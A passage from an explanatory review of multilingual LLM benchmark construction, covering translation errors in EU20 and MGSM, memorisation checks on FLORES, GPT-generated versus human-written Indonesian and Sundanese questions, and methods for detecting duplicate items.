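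With 100 questions per subject, the standard errors are up to 5 points, but the difference between mathematics and microeconomics is much too large to be due to chance. One possible reason is that translation preserves numbers but may not preserve the meaning of economic terms. Terminology can't be the whole explanation, because scores fell 40 points in geography and only 15 in international law, which also has many technical terms. Testing Yoruba-speaking economics students on the translated questions would show how many are still answerable.

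Spelling also causes problems in everyday vocabulary. Standard Yoruba uses accents for tone and dots under some letters, and these marks can change a word's meaning. For example, *ọkọ* means husband, *ọkọ́* means hoe and *ọkọ̀* means vehicle. Many people leave the marks out when they type, and readers can usually work out the word from context. In Y-NQ's sample entry, the Yoruba question has tone marks but the answers don't.

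Such inconsistency matters most when software scores the answers. A program that looks for exact matches will normally treat the marked and unmarked forms as different words, so a model can lose credit for a correctly spelled answer. Even words that look identical may not match, because Unicode lets a program store an accented letter either as one character or as a letter followed by a separate accent. Converting all the text to one Unicode form before scoring fixes this encoding problem. Stripping all the marks would fix the mismatch between marked and unmarked forms, but it would also make the Yoruba words for "husband" and "hoe" identical.

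A benchmark team can at least choose one convention and state it. Fully marked text is clearer and more formal, while unmarked text is closer to what many users type. Testing a model on both versions of the same items would show whether it depends on the marks.

### Sources that models may have memorised

A model that has learned an English test question with its answer may recognise it in Yoruba, so a translated public test is not a new one. MMLU and XNLI had been online for years before IrokoBench translated them. FLORES, a standard test for translation systems, has the same weakness because people translated one public set of English sentences into all its languages. The risk extends to tests built on FLORES, such as the reading test Belebele, which the Icelandic case below also examines for suspected machine translation.

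In *CULTIVAR*, Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested for this by changing the content of FLORES sentences while keeping their structure. They selected 200 sentences that each named at least two people, places, organisations or events. GPT-5.5 rewrote each sentence and its English translation to suit a particular country, and an annotator who knew both languages and had lived there accepted, edited or rejected the result. The finished set covers 27 combinations of language and place. For Yoruba in Nigeria, the annotator accepted 127 of the rewritten pairs and edited 73, mostly changing only the Yoruba.

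The team then had 32 open-weight models translate both versions into English. It scored them with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's word sequences match a reference, and calculated:

ΔBLEU = BLEU(localised) − BLEU(original)

A model that has learned to translate should score about the same on both, so a large drop suggests that the original sentences were unusually familiar to the model. For 30 models, the average change was less than 2.5 points in either direction. Aya Expanse 8B fell by 8.9 points and Seed-X-PPO-7B by 9.7. These two also had the highest scores on the original FLORES.

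Chen and colleagues looked for memorisation by counting words from the original English that reappeared in translations of the new sentences. The two models did not repeat significantly more of these words than other models did, so there is no direct evidence that they had memorised the text. They may instead have adapted too closely to FLORES's style. In a manual check of Chinese sentences set in China, Seed-X and Qwen3.5-9B each made 21 errors, but Seed-X had a BLEU score of 41.9 and Qwen 37.3.

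In Yoruba, the average score rose by 1.5 points after localisation, and the model rankings on the two versions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99. This supports using FLORES to rank models that translate from Yoruba. It is weaker evidence that nothing was memorised, because GPT-5.5's Yoruba may be plainer and easier to translate than the original translators', which could hide a drop in scores. The experiment covered only translation into English, so it gives little evidence of how well models write Yoruba.

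The Chinese results suggest that English-origin content can itself raise scores. BLEU was 0.9 points higher than on FLORES for Chinese sentences set in the United States, but 1.5 points lower for those set in China and 4.3 lower for those set in Singapore. A different annotator's habits could explain some of the difference, and Chinese names are harder to convert into English spelling than American ones.

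A similar comparison for IrokoBench would take fairly little work, since each Cultivar annotator needed 4 to 12 hours for 200 sentence pairs. AfriMGSM's 250 mathematics problems would be a good place to start, because changing the names, goods and numbers would show whether a model can still solve a problem when the published answer no longer applies.

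## Twenty European languages: English tests translated by machine

Paying translators, as the African projects did, gets expensive when a test has thousands of items and dozens of languages. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, report that fewer than 30 languages have comprehensive benchmarks that are not machine-translated. For most other languages, the practical options are a machine-translated test or none.

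EU20 is one of the largest machine-translated sets. In 2024, Klaudia Thellmann of TU Dresden and colleagues used DeepL to translate five English tests into 20 official EU languages. The tests have 29,768 scored items in English, which makes about 595,000 translations. Human translation would have cost over $200,000 at the rate of 35 cents a pair paid for IrokoBench in Nigeria, and many EU20 items are much longer than those pairs.

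Much of the same team has since published an audit of errors across all of EU20 and a smaller study of how those errors affect scores.

### How one word changes a question

In MMLU's "Moral Scenarios" questions, the model decides whether actions are morally wrong. In one French item, DeepL translated "Wrong" as *Faux*, which means "false", so the question appears to be about facts instead of morals. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model answered the English version correctly but the French one incorrectly.

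In a Slovenian item from the same subject, the options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" both became *Ni napačno, ni napačno* ("not wrong, not wrong"). If either is the correct answer, even a model that can solve the question has to guess between them.

A translation error that changes the units in a mathematics problem doesn't always make it unanswerable. The Danish translation of one problem changed "2 miles" to "3 km", so the listed answer may no longer follow from the numbers. The Romanian translation of a problem about the price of nuts changed pounds to kilograms throughout. Thellmann and colleagues count this as an error that invalidates the calculation, but if the change really is consistent, the arithmetic and the answer stay the same.

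### The audit of EU20

Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) began the full audit in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* by checking the structure of the files. The correct answer was always in the same position as in the English. However, 327 of the 10,042 items in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a short scene, had empty answer options in at least one language. DeepL seems to have mishandled options that were sentence fragments.

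The worked examples in the prompts also had faults. For HellaSwag, they were drawn from the test questions, so an item could appear with its answer in its own prompt. With 10 examples per prompt and about 10,000 items, this happens in about one in 1,000 prompts, which would raise even a guessing model's score by less than 0.1 points. The team released a version of EU20 with the structural faults repaired.

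Two automatic methods estimated translation quality. The first, xCOMET, is a neural network that scores a translation from 0 to 1. In the second, three LLMs (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Large) marked errors, and an item counted as clean if at least two of them found none. The ranges in the table cover the medians for the 20 languages.

| Test | Task | Items per language | Length in words | xCOMET score | Clean items |
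|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 3,548 | 27–44 | 0.97–0.98 | 72.6% |
| MMLU | Exam-style questions | 14,042 | 38–59 | 0.83–0.94 | 66.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 817 | 58–88 | 0.79–0.92 | 65.2% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,319 | 73–99 | 0.80–0.90 | 56.7% |
| HellaSwag | Continuing a scene | 10,042 | 112–183 | 0.42–0.65 | 19.3% |

The differences between tests were larger than those between languages. Danish, German and Swedish had the best xCOMET scores, and Latvian, Greek and Estonian were near the bottom.

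Thellmann and colleagues attribute HellaSwag's poor results mainly to the kind of text it contains, and partly to length. Length may matter more than they suggest. HellaSwag items are about 4.15 times as long as ARC items. If errors were as likely per word as in ARC, about 26% of HellaSwag items (0.726^4.15) would be clean, not far above the 19.3% the judges found. Anyone planning a human review should therefore budget by word count, because long items are the most likely to contain an error and take the longest to read.

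The audit also compared translation services on 2,378 MMLU questions in five languages. DeepL's median xCOMET score was higher than Global MMLU's in all five, for example 0.96 against 0.95 in German and 0.93 against 0.88 in Romanian. People had translated or edited at least part of the Global MMLU text, so either DeepL did better than they did or xCOMET gives higher scores to machine-translated phrasing.

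### How well automatic judges find errors

To check the judges in the error study, professional translators and linguists marked errors in 225 EU20 items, 25 in each of nine languages: Danish, Estonian, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Lithuanian, Romanian and Slovenian. Each language had one annotator, who highlighted every faulty stretch of text (a span), classified it and wrote a corrected translation. They marked about six spans per item on average.

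Thellmann and colleagues then compared these spans with those from automatic judges, using F1, a measure that combines two others. Recall is the share of the professional's spans that the judge also found. Precision is the share of the judge's spans that match one of the professional's. F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is 1 for perfect agreement and falls sharply if either part is low, so a judge can't do well by marking everything or only the most obvious mistake. Two spans counted as a match if their overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter one.

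| Judge | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| xCOMET | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Mistral Large | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.08 | 0.13 |

GPT-5.2 missed more than half of the spans that the professionals marked. Judging by its recall and F1, the professionals had also marked roughly three-quarters of the spans it did mark. Its F1 ranged from 0.34 in French to 0.78 in Slovenian. Each language had only one annotator, so this range may reflect the annotators' habits as much as the languages.

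Some of the disagreement is about where an error starts and ends. On another set, with one planted error per item, Mistral Large's F1 for errors of meaning rose from 0.34 to 0.60 when the scoring allowed a span to extend up to three words or word pieces too far on either side.

GPT-5.2 did much better at the simpler task of deciding whether an item had any error, with an F1 of 0.95. But a judge that labelled every item faulty would also score 0.95 if the professionals found an error in 90% of the items, which is plausible given six spans per item. The five automatic judges agreed with one another on this question hardly more than chance would predict.

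The three weakest judges in the table produced the audit's clean-item percentages. They miss most of the errors a professional marks, so the true percentages are probably lower. GPT-5.2 found errors in 63% of a sample from ARC, MMLU and GSM8K, whereas the audit's percentages for those tests imply about 35%. Judges like these can help decide which items people should read first, but an item they pass may still be faulty.

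### How much errors lower scores

The error study next tested whether models do worse on badly translated items. Simply comparing scores on well and badly translated items would be misleading, because some questions are hard or faulty in English too. For example, one ARC question has "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and DeepL translated the mistake into German.

The team used 651 translated items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, with 4,993 answers from eight open-weight models. They fitted a logistic regression, a formula that estimates the probability of a right answer from several factors at once:

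P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aT + bS + cE + d))

T is 1 if a judge marked an error in the translation, S is 1 if GPT-5.2 marked a fault in the English original, and E is 1 if the model being tested answered the English version correctly. The term d adjusts for the language, the test and the model. The fitted value of a measures how translation errors relate to accuracy when the other factors are equal.

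With GPT-5.2 as the judge, a translation error lowered the chance of a correct answer by 6.76 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 10.6). With the other three LLM judges, the drop was 5.6 to 7.5 points. With xCOMET, it was 4.6 points, and the confidence interval just reached zero. Errors in the original English lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points, but the confidence intervals included zero.

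Since 63% of the answers were to items with a marked error, the overall loss is about

0.63 × 6.76 ≈ 4.3 points

The models answered 73.0% of the items correctly in English and 58.9% in translation. Marked translation errors would account for 4.3 points of this 14.1-point gap, or about 30%. The rest could come from the models' weaker skills in the target languages, translation errors that GPT-5.2 missed, or both.

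These results are correlational. The researchers compared items with and without errors, so other differences between the two groups could contribute to the drop. For example, long or subtle questions are harder to translate and may also be harder for a model to answer in its weaker languages. Controlling for the English answer removes only the difficulty that already exists in English. Random mistakes by the judge, however, would make the estimated effect too small. A direct test would run the models on the professionals' corrected translations of the 225 items and compare the scores.

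Thellmann and colleagues also used the formula to predict how the eight models would score without any translation errors. The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of almost exactly 1. They conclude that translation errors lower all the models' scores by a similar amount and rarely change their order. However, the formula assumes a similar penalty because it uses the same value of *a* for all eight models. It would not show whether poor Slovenian translations lowered one model's score far more than another's.

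The same exercise predicted smaller gains than the calculation above. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, removing the errors would add 2.0 to 2.5 points, and the intervals included zero. Across three judges, the predicted gains ranged from about 1 to 4.6 points, so 4.3 is near the top of this study's plausible range. Thellmann and colleagues cite earlier work on Spanish MMLU by Plaza and colleagues, who found that mistranslations lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 6% to 13%.

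### Correcting MGSM

Published results on MGSM, a translated test of mathematics problems, had shown a consistent gap between languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) repaired faulty problems, evaluated the models more carefully, and found that the gap effectively disappeared for the strongest models it tested.

This is more direct evidence than a regression, but it doesn't show how many points models lost to wrong problems and how many to a scoring program that misread correct answers, because both were fixed at once. MGSM had these faults even though professional translators produced it.

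Removing the errors appears to close the whole gap on MGSM but only about 30% of it on the EU20 sample, probably partly because the models differed. The strongest systems solve nearly all of MGSM's problems, so faulty items make up a large share of their remaining errors. EU20's eight models were smaller, and many of the questions themselves were hard for them. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* warns that harder tests may still reveal large differences between languages.

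### Can translated wording raise scores?

Other researchers worry that translation makes a test too easy, because the wording typical of translated text may suit a model that learned mostly from English. In the XNLI experiments by Artetxe and colleagues, training on translated text raised scores by several points. Gender endings in a translation can also reveal the answer.

Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, separate the two effects. They compare the score on a translated test with the score on an imaginary version of the same items in natural language:

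translated score − natural score = gain from English cues + effect of translation errors

They call the first term on the right the "translation tax". Suppose a model would score 70% on natural Greek questions. If English cues add 3 points and translation errors take away 4, it scores 69% on translated ones. Comparing faulty translations with sound ones, as the EU20 study did, would reveal the 4-point loss but miss the 3-point gain, because sound translations contain English cues too. The net effect of translation on scores may be positive, negative or close to zero.

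Nobody can observe the natural score directly, so Lin and colleagues tried four ways of estimating the gain in Chinese. They mainly used 228 questions from the professionally translated MMMLU.

- **Translating back into English.** Three GPT models answered the original English questions and English versions translated back from Chinese, including 100 from the reading test Belebele. They scored 2.2 points lower on the second kind (95% interval 0.1 to 4.4). The loss could come from missing cues or from errors in the extra translation. Without one model that often gave no readable answer, it was 1.5 points and the interval included zero.
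- **Rating the cues.** An LLM rated how visible the English source was in 26 items. All but one of them showed no difference in score to explain, so this test was uninformative.
- **Comparing with local exams.** The GPT models scored about the same on MMMLU and on INCLUDE's Chinese exam questions. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek-chat and Qwen-max, scored 7.8 and 12.5 points lower on MMMLU, while a third, GLM-4.5, scored 4 points higher. The two sets cover different material, so the translation may not be responsible.
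- **Rewriting the Chinese.** An LLM rewrote 119 of the translated questions in more natural Chinese, keeping their meaning and answers. Across five models, scores rose by 2.5 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.1.

The first and last results are both small and positive, but they suggest opposite conclusions. Rewriting the questions in natural wording raised scores slightly or made no difference, whereas it should have lowered them if English cues had been helping the models.

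Lin and colleagues give more weight to a pattern within the rewritten questions. Scores rose by 10.3 points on items they call "high-residue", which all three GPT models had answered correctly in English but at least one had failed in Chinese. Scores fell by 1.5 points on "low-residue" items, which all three had answered correctly in both languages. Because they sorted the items by these earlier answers, any change of wording would tend to raise scores in the first group, where there were failures to reverse, and lower them in the second, where the GPT models could only get worse. This is the same kind of selection effect as in IndQA's filter, and it makes the pattern weak evidence about translated wording.

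The audit did find a clear fault in two of the 228 sampled MMMLU items, both in world history: the English and Chinese versions were completely different questions. Checking whether the correct option had the same letter in both languages was enough to find them, and this check takes almost no effort.

Thellmann and colleagues cite a study by Choenni and colleagues, presented at the translation conference WMT in 2025, as evidence that machine-translated tests may overestimate what models can do. The study's main finding, however, concerns the choice of languages. Choenni and colleagues machine-translated test data into 198 languages and found that the low-resource languages in common benchmarks give too favourable a picture of low-resource languages in general. That would be a problem even if every translation were perfect. For example, a model's average score across the 20 EU languages in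 EU20 is weak evidence of how well it handles Maltese or Irish, which EU20 leaves out.

### MuBench's automatic filters

Instead of measuring errors afterwards, a team can try to remove them before release. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MuBench*, did this for 12 English tests in 61 languages, using GPT-4o at almost every step:

1. GPT-4o translated each item as a whole, with tags around the question and options so that software could separate them again.
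2. It translated the result back into English and rated from 1 to 5 how well the meaning had survived.
3. It rated from 1 to 5 how free the translation was of unnecessary English.
4. Items that scored below 3 on either scale went back for another translation.
5. GPT-4o flagged questions that a change of culture might affect.

The team then removed the culturally sensitive items and those that still had the lowest ratings. If an item failed in one language, they removed it from all 61. This keeps the test parallel, but one bad Khmer translation can remove a question from the other 60 languages. The total fell from 4.33 million samples to 3.92 million. GPQA kept all its questions, while MMLU lost about 12% and TruthfulQA lost 28%. The remaining questions tend to be easy to translate and depend little on culture, so MuBench may understate the difficulties models have with more ordinary text.

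Human experts rated 2,000 samples in each of 17 languages, slightly more than in the earlier version that Yukhymenko and colleagues criticised. Their average ratings were mostly between 4.6 and 5. Han and colleagues say that GPT-4o's ratings were lower and therefore cautious. In Japanese, though, GPT-4o gave 4.0 for freedom from English, while the experts gave 3.6. The published ratings include no Indian or sub-Saharan African language, so they don't show whether GPT-4o's ratings were cautious in Tamil or Swahili, where they are more likely to be wrong.

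The experts also compared 100 MuBench translations per language with the professional ones in MMMLU. The average ratings for meaning were almost identical, at 4.71 for MuBench and 4.74 for MMMLU. MuBench was clearly worse in Chinese (3.85 against 4.31) and slightly better in Spanish. For widely spoken languages, GPT-4o's filtered translations therefore seem about as good as MMMLU's human translations, but this result can't be extended to all 61 languages.

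### Newer translation models

DeepL translated EU20 in 2024, and LLMs have improved a lot since then. Yukhymenko and colleagues cite WMT24++, a translation test in 55 languages and dialects. Leading LLMs beat DeepL and Google Translate on it in every language pair. Yukhymenko and colleagues retranslated MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test, into various combinations of eight languages, including Greek, Ukrainian and Estonian.

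The main idea was to have the model produce several translations of each item and then improve on them. The first method had the model combine the best parts of all the candidates. The second had it rank the candidates repeatedly, with each one appearing once in every position, and then correct the winner. The rotation was meant to stop the model from favouring a candidate because of its place in the list, but some preference for the second position remained. With five candidates, the first method needs 6 model calls per item and the second needs 11.

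Four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters scored higher on the new translations than on existing ones such as MuBench and Global MMLU. The average gains were 3.4 points on WinoGrande, 2.4 on ARC, 1.6 on HellaSwag and 0.9 on MMLU. These gains are about as large as the losses that the EU20 study attributed to translation errors. When Gemini 2.5 Flash compared two Ukrainian translations of MMLU, it preferred the new one on 62% of questions and Global MMLU's on 14%.

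Higher scores don't prove that a translation is better, as the Yoruba version of Global MMLU showed. Some repairs here should have lowered scores, such as removing gender endings that gave away the answer in WinoGrande. The judge's preference makes it more likely that the translations really improved, but both the translators and the judge were LLMs. The best comparison with human translation is in Bulgarian, where models did better on a professional translation of WinoGrande than on the new automatic one. Yukhymenko and colleagues take this as a sign that some tests still need people.

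The translators in that study, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are themselves out of date. But native speakers found many faults in the Indic-LLM-Eval-Suite, which leading LLMs translated in 2026. Current models may do better in European languages, which have more training data. A simple test would be to have a current model retranslate the 225 EU20 items that professionals marked, ask the same annotators to mark the new translations without telling them which system produced them, and count the errors again.

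## Indonesian and Sundanese: the same topics given to people and to a language model

LLMs can also write new questions instead of translating English ones. To compare these with human-written questions, Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues gave the same topics to native speakers and to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (2024). They worked in Indonesian, Indonesia's national language, and Sundanese, a regional language with 34 million speakers but little digital text.

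The experiment ran in late 2023, so its error rates for GPT-4 Turbo are out of date. The design is still useful because giving people and a model the same topics makes their questions much easier to compare.

### Three ways to get a question

The team built multiple-choice questions with five options, in three ways:

- **Human writing.** An annotator listed 150 concepts in each of five categories (food, places, culture, history and activities). In each language, two native speakers wrote a question about each concept, relying on their own knowledge. Five others then answered every question, and the team dropped those that more than three of them marked as ambiguous. This left 1,498 questions in Indonesian and 1,499 in Sundanese.
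- **Generation.** GPT-4 Turbo received the same concepts, up to five at a time, and wrote questions, options and answers directly in each language. The team removed duplicates and questions that didn't mention their concept, leaving 1,063 in Indonesian and 1,183 in Sundanese.
- **Adaptation.** The team selected about 2,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, an English test, that had unfamiliar concepts or Western names and places. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote them in Indonesian to suit Indonesia, so a question about koalas became one about orangutans. Google Translate then turned the Indonesian into Sundanese. After filtering, 1,855 questions remained in each language.

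The team used translation software for the last step because GPT-4 Turbo made errors in about 90% of a trial sample when adapting questions directly into Sundanese. One error was a "garuda puspa", an eagle that doesn't exist.

### Errors in the questions and options

Putri and colleagues then checked 300 generated questions per language and 158 adapted ones, counting even a small typo as an error:

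| | Generated, Indonesian | Generated, Sundanese | Adapted, Indonesian | Adapted, Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions without errors | 69% | 51% | 75% | 15% |
| Sets of options without errors | 93% | 59% | 63% | 39% |
| Options partly in the wrong language | 0% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Invalid options, such as no right answer | 5.7% | 8.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

In Sundanese, direct generation was clearly better than adaptation followed by machine translation. In Indonesian, adapted questions did slightly better, but the 7-point difference has a standard error of over 4 points and could easily be due to chance.

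Most of these errors would probably have little effect on a score. In the adapted Indonesian options, the most common fault was a typo or a missing capital letter, as in "indonesia". GPT-4 Turbo's Sundanese options often slipped into Indonesian, which most Sundanese speakers also understand. Questions with no right answer are much more serious, and they were more common in the generated sets. Adaptation had the advantage of starting from English questions whose answers people had already settled.

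The poor Sundanese result also shows that an automatic filter can guarantee little. The team translated each Sundanese question back into Indonesian and kept it only if software rated its similarity to the original at least 0.9 out of 1. The adapted Sundanese questions had all passed this filter, yet 85% of those checked contained an error.

The human questions have no comparable error rate because the team corrected them before release. Some first drafts had similar faults. One asked which cakes people serve at Eid and offered five options that were all correct. Another asked what people usually do at a railway station and marked "accompany friends or relatives" as correct and getting on and off trains as wrong. GPT-4 Turbo's questions did not go through this revision, so part of the difference in quality comes from the checking.

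### Crackers and cultural depth

For the concept *kerupuk* (crackers), GPT-4 Turbo generated a question about what crackers are usually made of, with tapioca flour as the answer. A human writer asked what *kerupuk rambak* is made of, and the answer was animal skin. The human writer's question requires knowing a particular kind of cracker.

The same thing happened with other concepts. For "mountain", GPT-4 Turbo generated a question about where mountains are usually found, while a person asked for the highest mountain in Indonesia. For "era", the model generated one about the end of the Cold War, while a person asked how long Indonesia's New Order government lasted.

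The human-written questions were not always better. For "dance", GPT-4 Turbo asked which of five dances comes from Bali and gave Kecak as the answer, but another option, Pendet, is also Balinese. The human question on the same concept gave Pendet as the answer, but one of its wrong options was the *topeng*, or mask dance, which Bali also has.

Putri and colleagues also compared vocabulary. The human questions contained 8,596 different words and the generated ones 6,677. This gap probably overstates the difference in variety, because the human set has about a third more questions, and larger collections usually contain more different words. They report that 39.75% of the human vocabulary appeared in the generated set and 65.48% of the generated vocabulary in the human set. These percentages can't both be based on the word counts above, because the first would imply about 3,400 shared words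 and the second about 4,400. The examples are better evidence of cultural depth than the word counts.

The human set cost more than $3,000, or about $1 per question, including the five extra answers to each. Putri and colleagues suggest having people revise generated questions as a cheaper alternative. The saving depends on how many of those questions are good enough to keep, and an Indonesian group in Global PIQA kept only about one in seven.

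### Higher scores on generated questions

Models generally scored higher on GPT-4 Turbo's questions than on those written by people. The most likely reason is that general questions about crackers and mountains are easier. Errors in the generated questions should have lowered scores, though correcting a sample of them made little difference.

The gap was especially large for MistralOrca, a small model trained mainly on English. Putri and colleagues take this to mean that a model can answer many generated questions without special training in Indonesian or Sundanese. But MistralOrca's developers had also trained it on answers from GPT-4, so it may simply have been familiar with the kind of questions and facts that GPT-4 Turbo tends to use.

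The question format also affected scores. On 100 of the human-written Indonesian questions, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from about 90% to 75% when it had to answer without seeing the options. Some of that drop came from unclear questions. For example, one question asked which dishes people eat with chopsticks but didn't mention Indonesia. GPT-4 Turbo listed sushi and ramen, and the team marked this wrong because they expected Indonesian noodle dishes.

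### Too many komodos

When GPT-4 Turbo adapted English questions, most of its choices were sensible. For example, it replaced snow with volcanic ashfall and a beaver with a komodo, the giant lizard found on a few Indonesian islands. The team judged 96% of the Indonesian concepts they checked to be correct. But "komodo" came up far more often than any other concept in the adapted set. A reviewer checking questions one at a time could approve every komodo question without noticing the repetition.

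Repetition of this kind can take several forms:

- An exact copy has the same text as another item.
- A near-duplicate tests almost the same thing, perhaps in different words. "Where do komodos live?" and "On which islands could you see a wild komodo?" are near-duplicates.
- A repeated idea returns to the same subject but tests different knowledge, as in "Where do komodos live?" and "What do komodos eat?"

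Exact copies of a question add no information, and near-duplicates add little. Questions that repeat an idea test something new, but too many of them give one subject too much weight. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) gives the example of a reasoning test with many similar chemistry questions, which rewards knowledge of chemistry more than its name suggests.

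GPT-4 Turbo chose the replacement concepts for the adapted set itself, and it repeated some too often. People supplied 750 different concepts for the generated set, which prevented similar repetition. Writing such a list takes far less work than writing all the questions.

### Finding repeated items

Software can find exact copies by putting all the text into one Unicode form, removing differences in capitals and spacing, and comparing the results. Near-duplicates are harder to find. One method is to split both items into pieces and calculate their Jaccard similarity:

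similarity = pieces found in both items / different pieces found in either item

Comparing whole words works badly in languages that build many forms from one root. In Indonesian, *berkunjung* (to visit), *kunjungan* (a visit) and *dikunjungi* (visited) all come from *kunjung*, but the comparison treats them as unrelated. For SEA-NLI, a multilingual test described below, researchers ran a word-based filter only on the English versions because no reliable software could split text into words in all eight of the test's Southeast Asian languages.

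Comparing short runs of characters works better. *Berkunjung* contains seven different runs of four letters and *kunjungan* contains six. They share four (*kunj*, *unju*, *njun* and *jung*), so their similarity is 4/9, or 0.44. The method works less well when a prefix replaces the first letter of the root, as some Indonesian prefixes do. *Menulis* (to write) and *ditulis* (written) both come from *tulis*, but they share only one run out of seven, a similarity of 0.14. Questions that test different things can also look alike, such as "What are crackers usually made of?" and "What are drums usually made of?"

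An embedding avoids some of these problems. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Cosine similarity then compares the directions of two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two questions is 1 when their embedding vectors point in exactly the same direction. This measure can match questions that have no words in common, but it may also give a high score to two komodo questions with different answers. Its accuracy also depends on how well the network represents the language, and it may represent Sundanese poorly.

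A similarity cut-off that works with one embedding network may not suit another. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar people's answers to the same prompts were in 13 languages. The same answers had an average similarity of 0.66 with one network and 0.73 with another. A team should therefore have native speakers read some pairs just above and below the cut-off before using it to delete anything.

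The models' results can also reveal repetition. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) treats two items as redundant if their texts are similar or if they produce similar patterns of results across models. Comparing results doesn't require language tools, so it could help in Sundanese. However, it requires results from many models, and two unrelated questions can produce the same pattern because only strong models can answer either.

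### How many items a test is really worth

Repetition makes a test less precise than its size suggests. The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would give the same precision. For n items in clusters of equal size, it is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of items in each cluster and r is the correlation within a cluster, meaning how closely a model's results on two items from the same cluster go together. If r is 0, the items are independent. If r is 1, a model gets either all the items in a cluster right or all of them wrong. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 80% and r is 0.3. If it gets one item right, it has an 86% chance of getting another in the same cluster right. If it gets the first one wrong, the chance is 56%.

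With 1,000 items in clusters of five and r = 0.3, the effective sample size is

1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 1,000 / 2.2 ≈ 455

At 80% accuracy, the standard error rises from 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points.

A correlation (r) of 0.3 is realistic for items that are close repeats of each other. Miller reports standard errors for MGSM with and without grouping the ten versions of each problem. These imply that r was about 0.28 and that the 2,500 items gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. Items that only share a subject would probably be less correlated.

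The formula assumes equal clusters, and one large cluster can do more damage than many small ones. Imagine that 100 of 1,000 items are about komodos and the other 900 are unrelated. Even if r is only 0.1 among the komodo questions, the effective sample size is about 500:

1,000² / (900 + 100 × (1 + 99 × 0.1)) ≈ 503

The human-written set is also somewhat clustered, because two people wrote about each concept. If r were 0.3 within these pairs, the roughly 1,500 questions per language would give about as much information as 1,150 independent ones. The true number is probably higher, since two people given "crackers" may ask about quite different things.

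### Newer models in Sundanese and Javanese

The closest repeat of the experiment is by Pranida, Genadi and Koto (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages*. They collected short stories in Sundanese and Javanese, each with a right and a wrong ending. Six LLMs and native speakers wrote stories on the same 12 cultural topics. For comparison, the team machine-translated existing Indonesian stories, and native speakers corrected and localised them. Two native speakers then rated 50 stories of each kind per language:

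| Source | Correct, Sundanese | Culturally relevant, Sundanese | Correct, Javanese | Culturally relevant, Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 96% | 96% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86% | 92% | 92% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 70% | 54% | 44% |
| Corrected machine translation | 100% | 14% | 100% | 18% |
| Native speakers | 100% | 96% | 100% | 66% |

The best LLMs matched native writers on cultural relevance, but relevance is an easier standard to meet than the depth of the *kerupuk rambak* question. The low relevance of the translated stories is probably due largely to their subjects, which did not come from the 12 cultural topics.

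The human stories that received perfect scores had already passed a check. A second native speaker had tried to choose the right ending for each story, and the team discarded any that this person got wrong. This removed 71 of the 600 Javanese stories (12%) but only five of the Sundanese ones. GPT-4o's 4% error rate in Javanese may therefore be no worse than that of unchecked human writing.

The vocabulary figures give clearer evidence of repetition than those from 2024. GPT-4o used 3,444 different words in 1,000 Sundanese stories, while people used 4,693 in about 600. Within short stretches of text, the share of different words was almost the same (0.82 and 0.84), so GPT-4o's individual passages were about as varied as human ones, but it reused the same words from story to story. Correctness also needs checking, because Mixtral used 4,584 different words in Sundanese and the raters judged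 none of its stories correct.

Human writing was also much cheaper here. The four native speakers wrote 1,200 stories and corrected 1,000 translations. Each earned 1.25 million rupiah (roughly $80) for about eight days' work. Pranida and colleagues based the pay on Indonesia's minimum wage, whereas Putri and colleagues paid above South Korea's minimum wage.

### Generation and adaptation in 2026

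In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write sentence pairs in eight Southeast Asian languages, including Indonesian but not Sundanese. The model worked from Wikipedia topics, and 27 native speakers checked the results. In the pilot, they found problems such as language errors or ambiguity in 8.75% of the sampled pairs. After the team improved the prompts and filtered the output, the rate in the finished set was 1.48%.

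However, the native speakers also changed 8.89% of the labels, which state whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other. This figure may overstate how often GPT-5.2 gets a label wrong, because the team kept only pairs that two simpler programs had classified differently from the label. A program that correctly classifies a mislabelled pair also disagrees with its label, so faulty items were more likely to be kept, as with IndQA's filter. The human check was still necessary, because a test with 9% of its answers wrong would be of little use for comparing strong models.

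Using another LLM for the check is less reliable. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026), which has 12,939 generated cultural questions in Indonesian and English, estimates that its LLM judge may have been wrong about roughly 22% of those it accepted. (The Icelandic case below compares generated questions that people had checked with ones they had not.)

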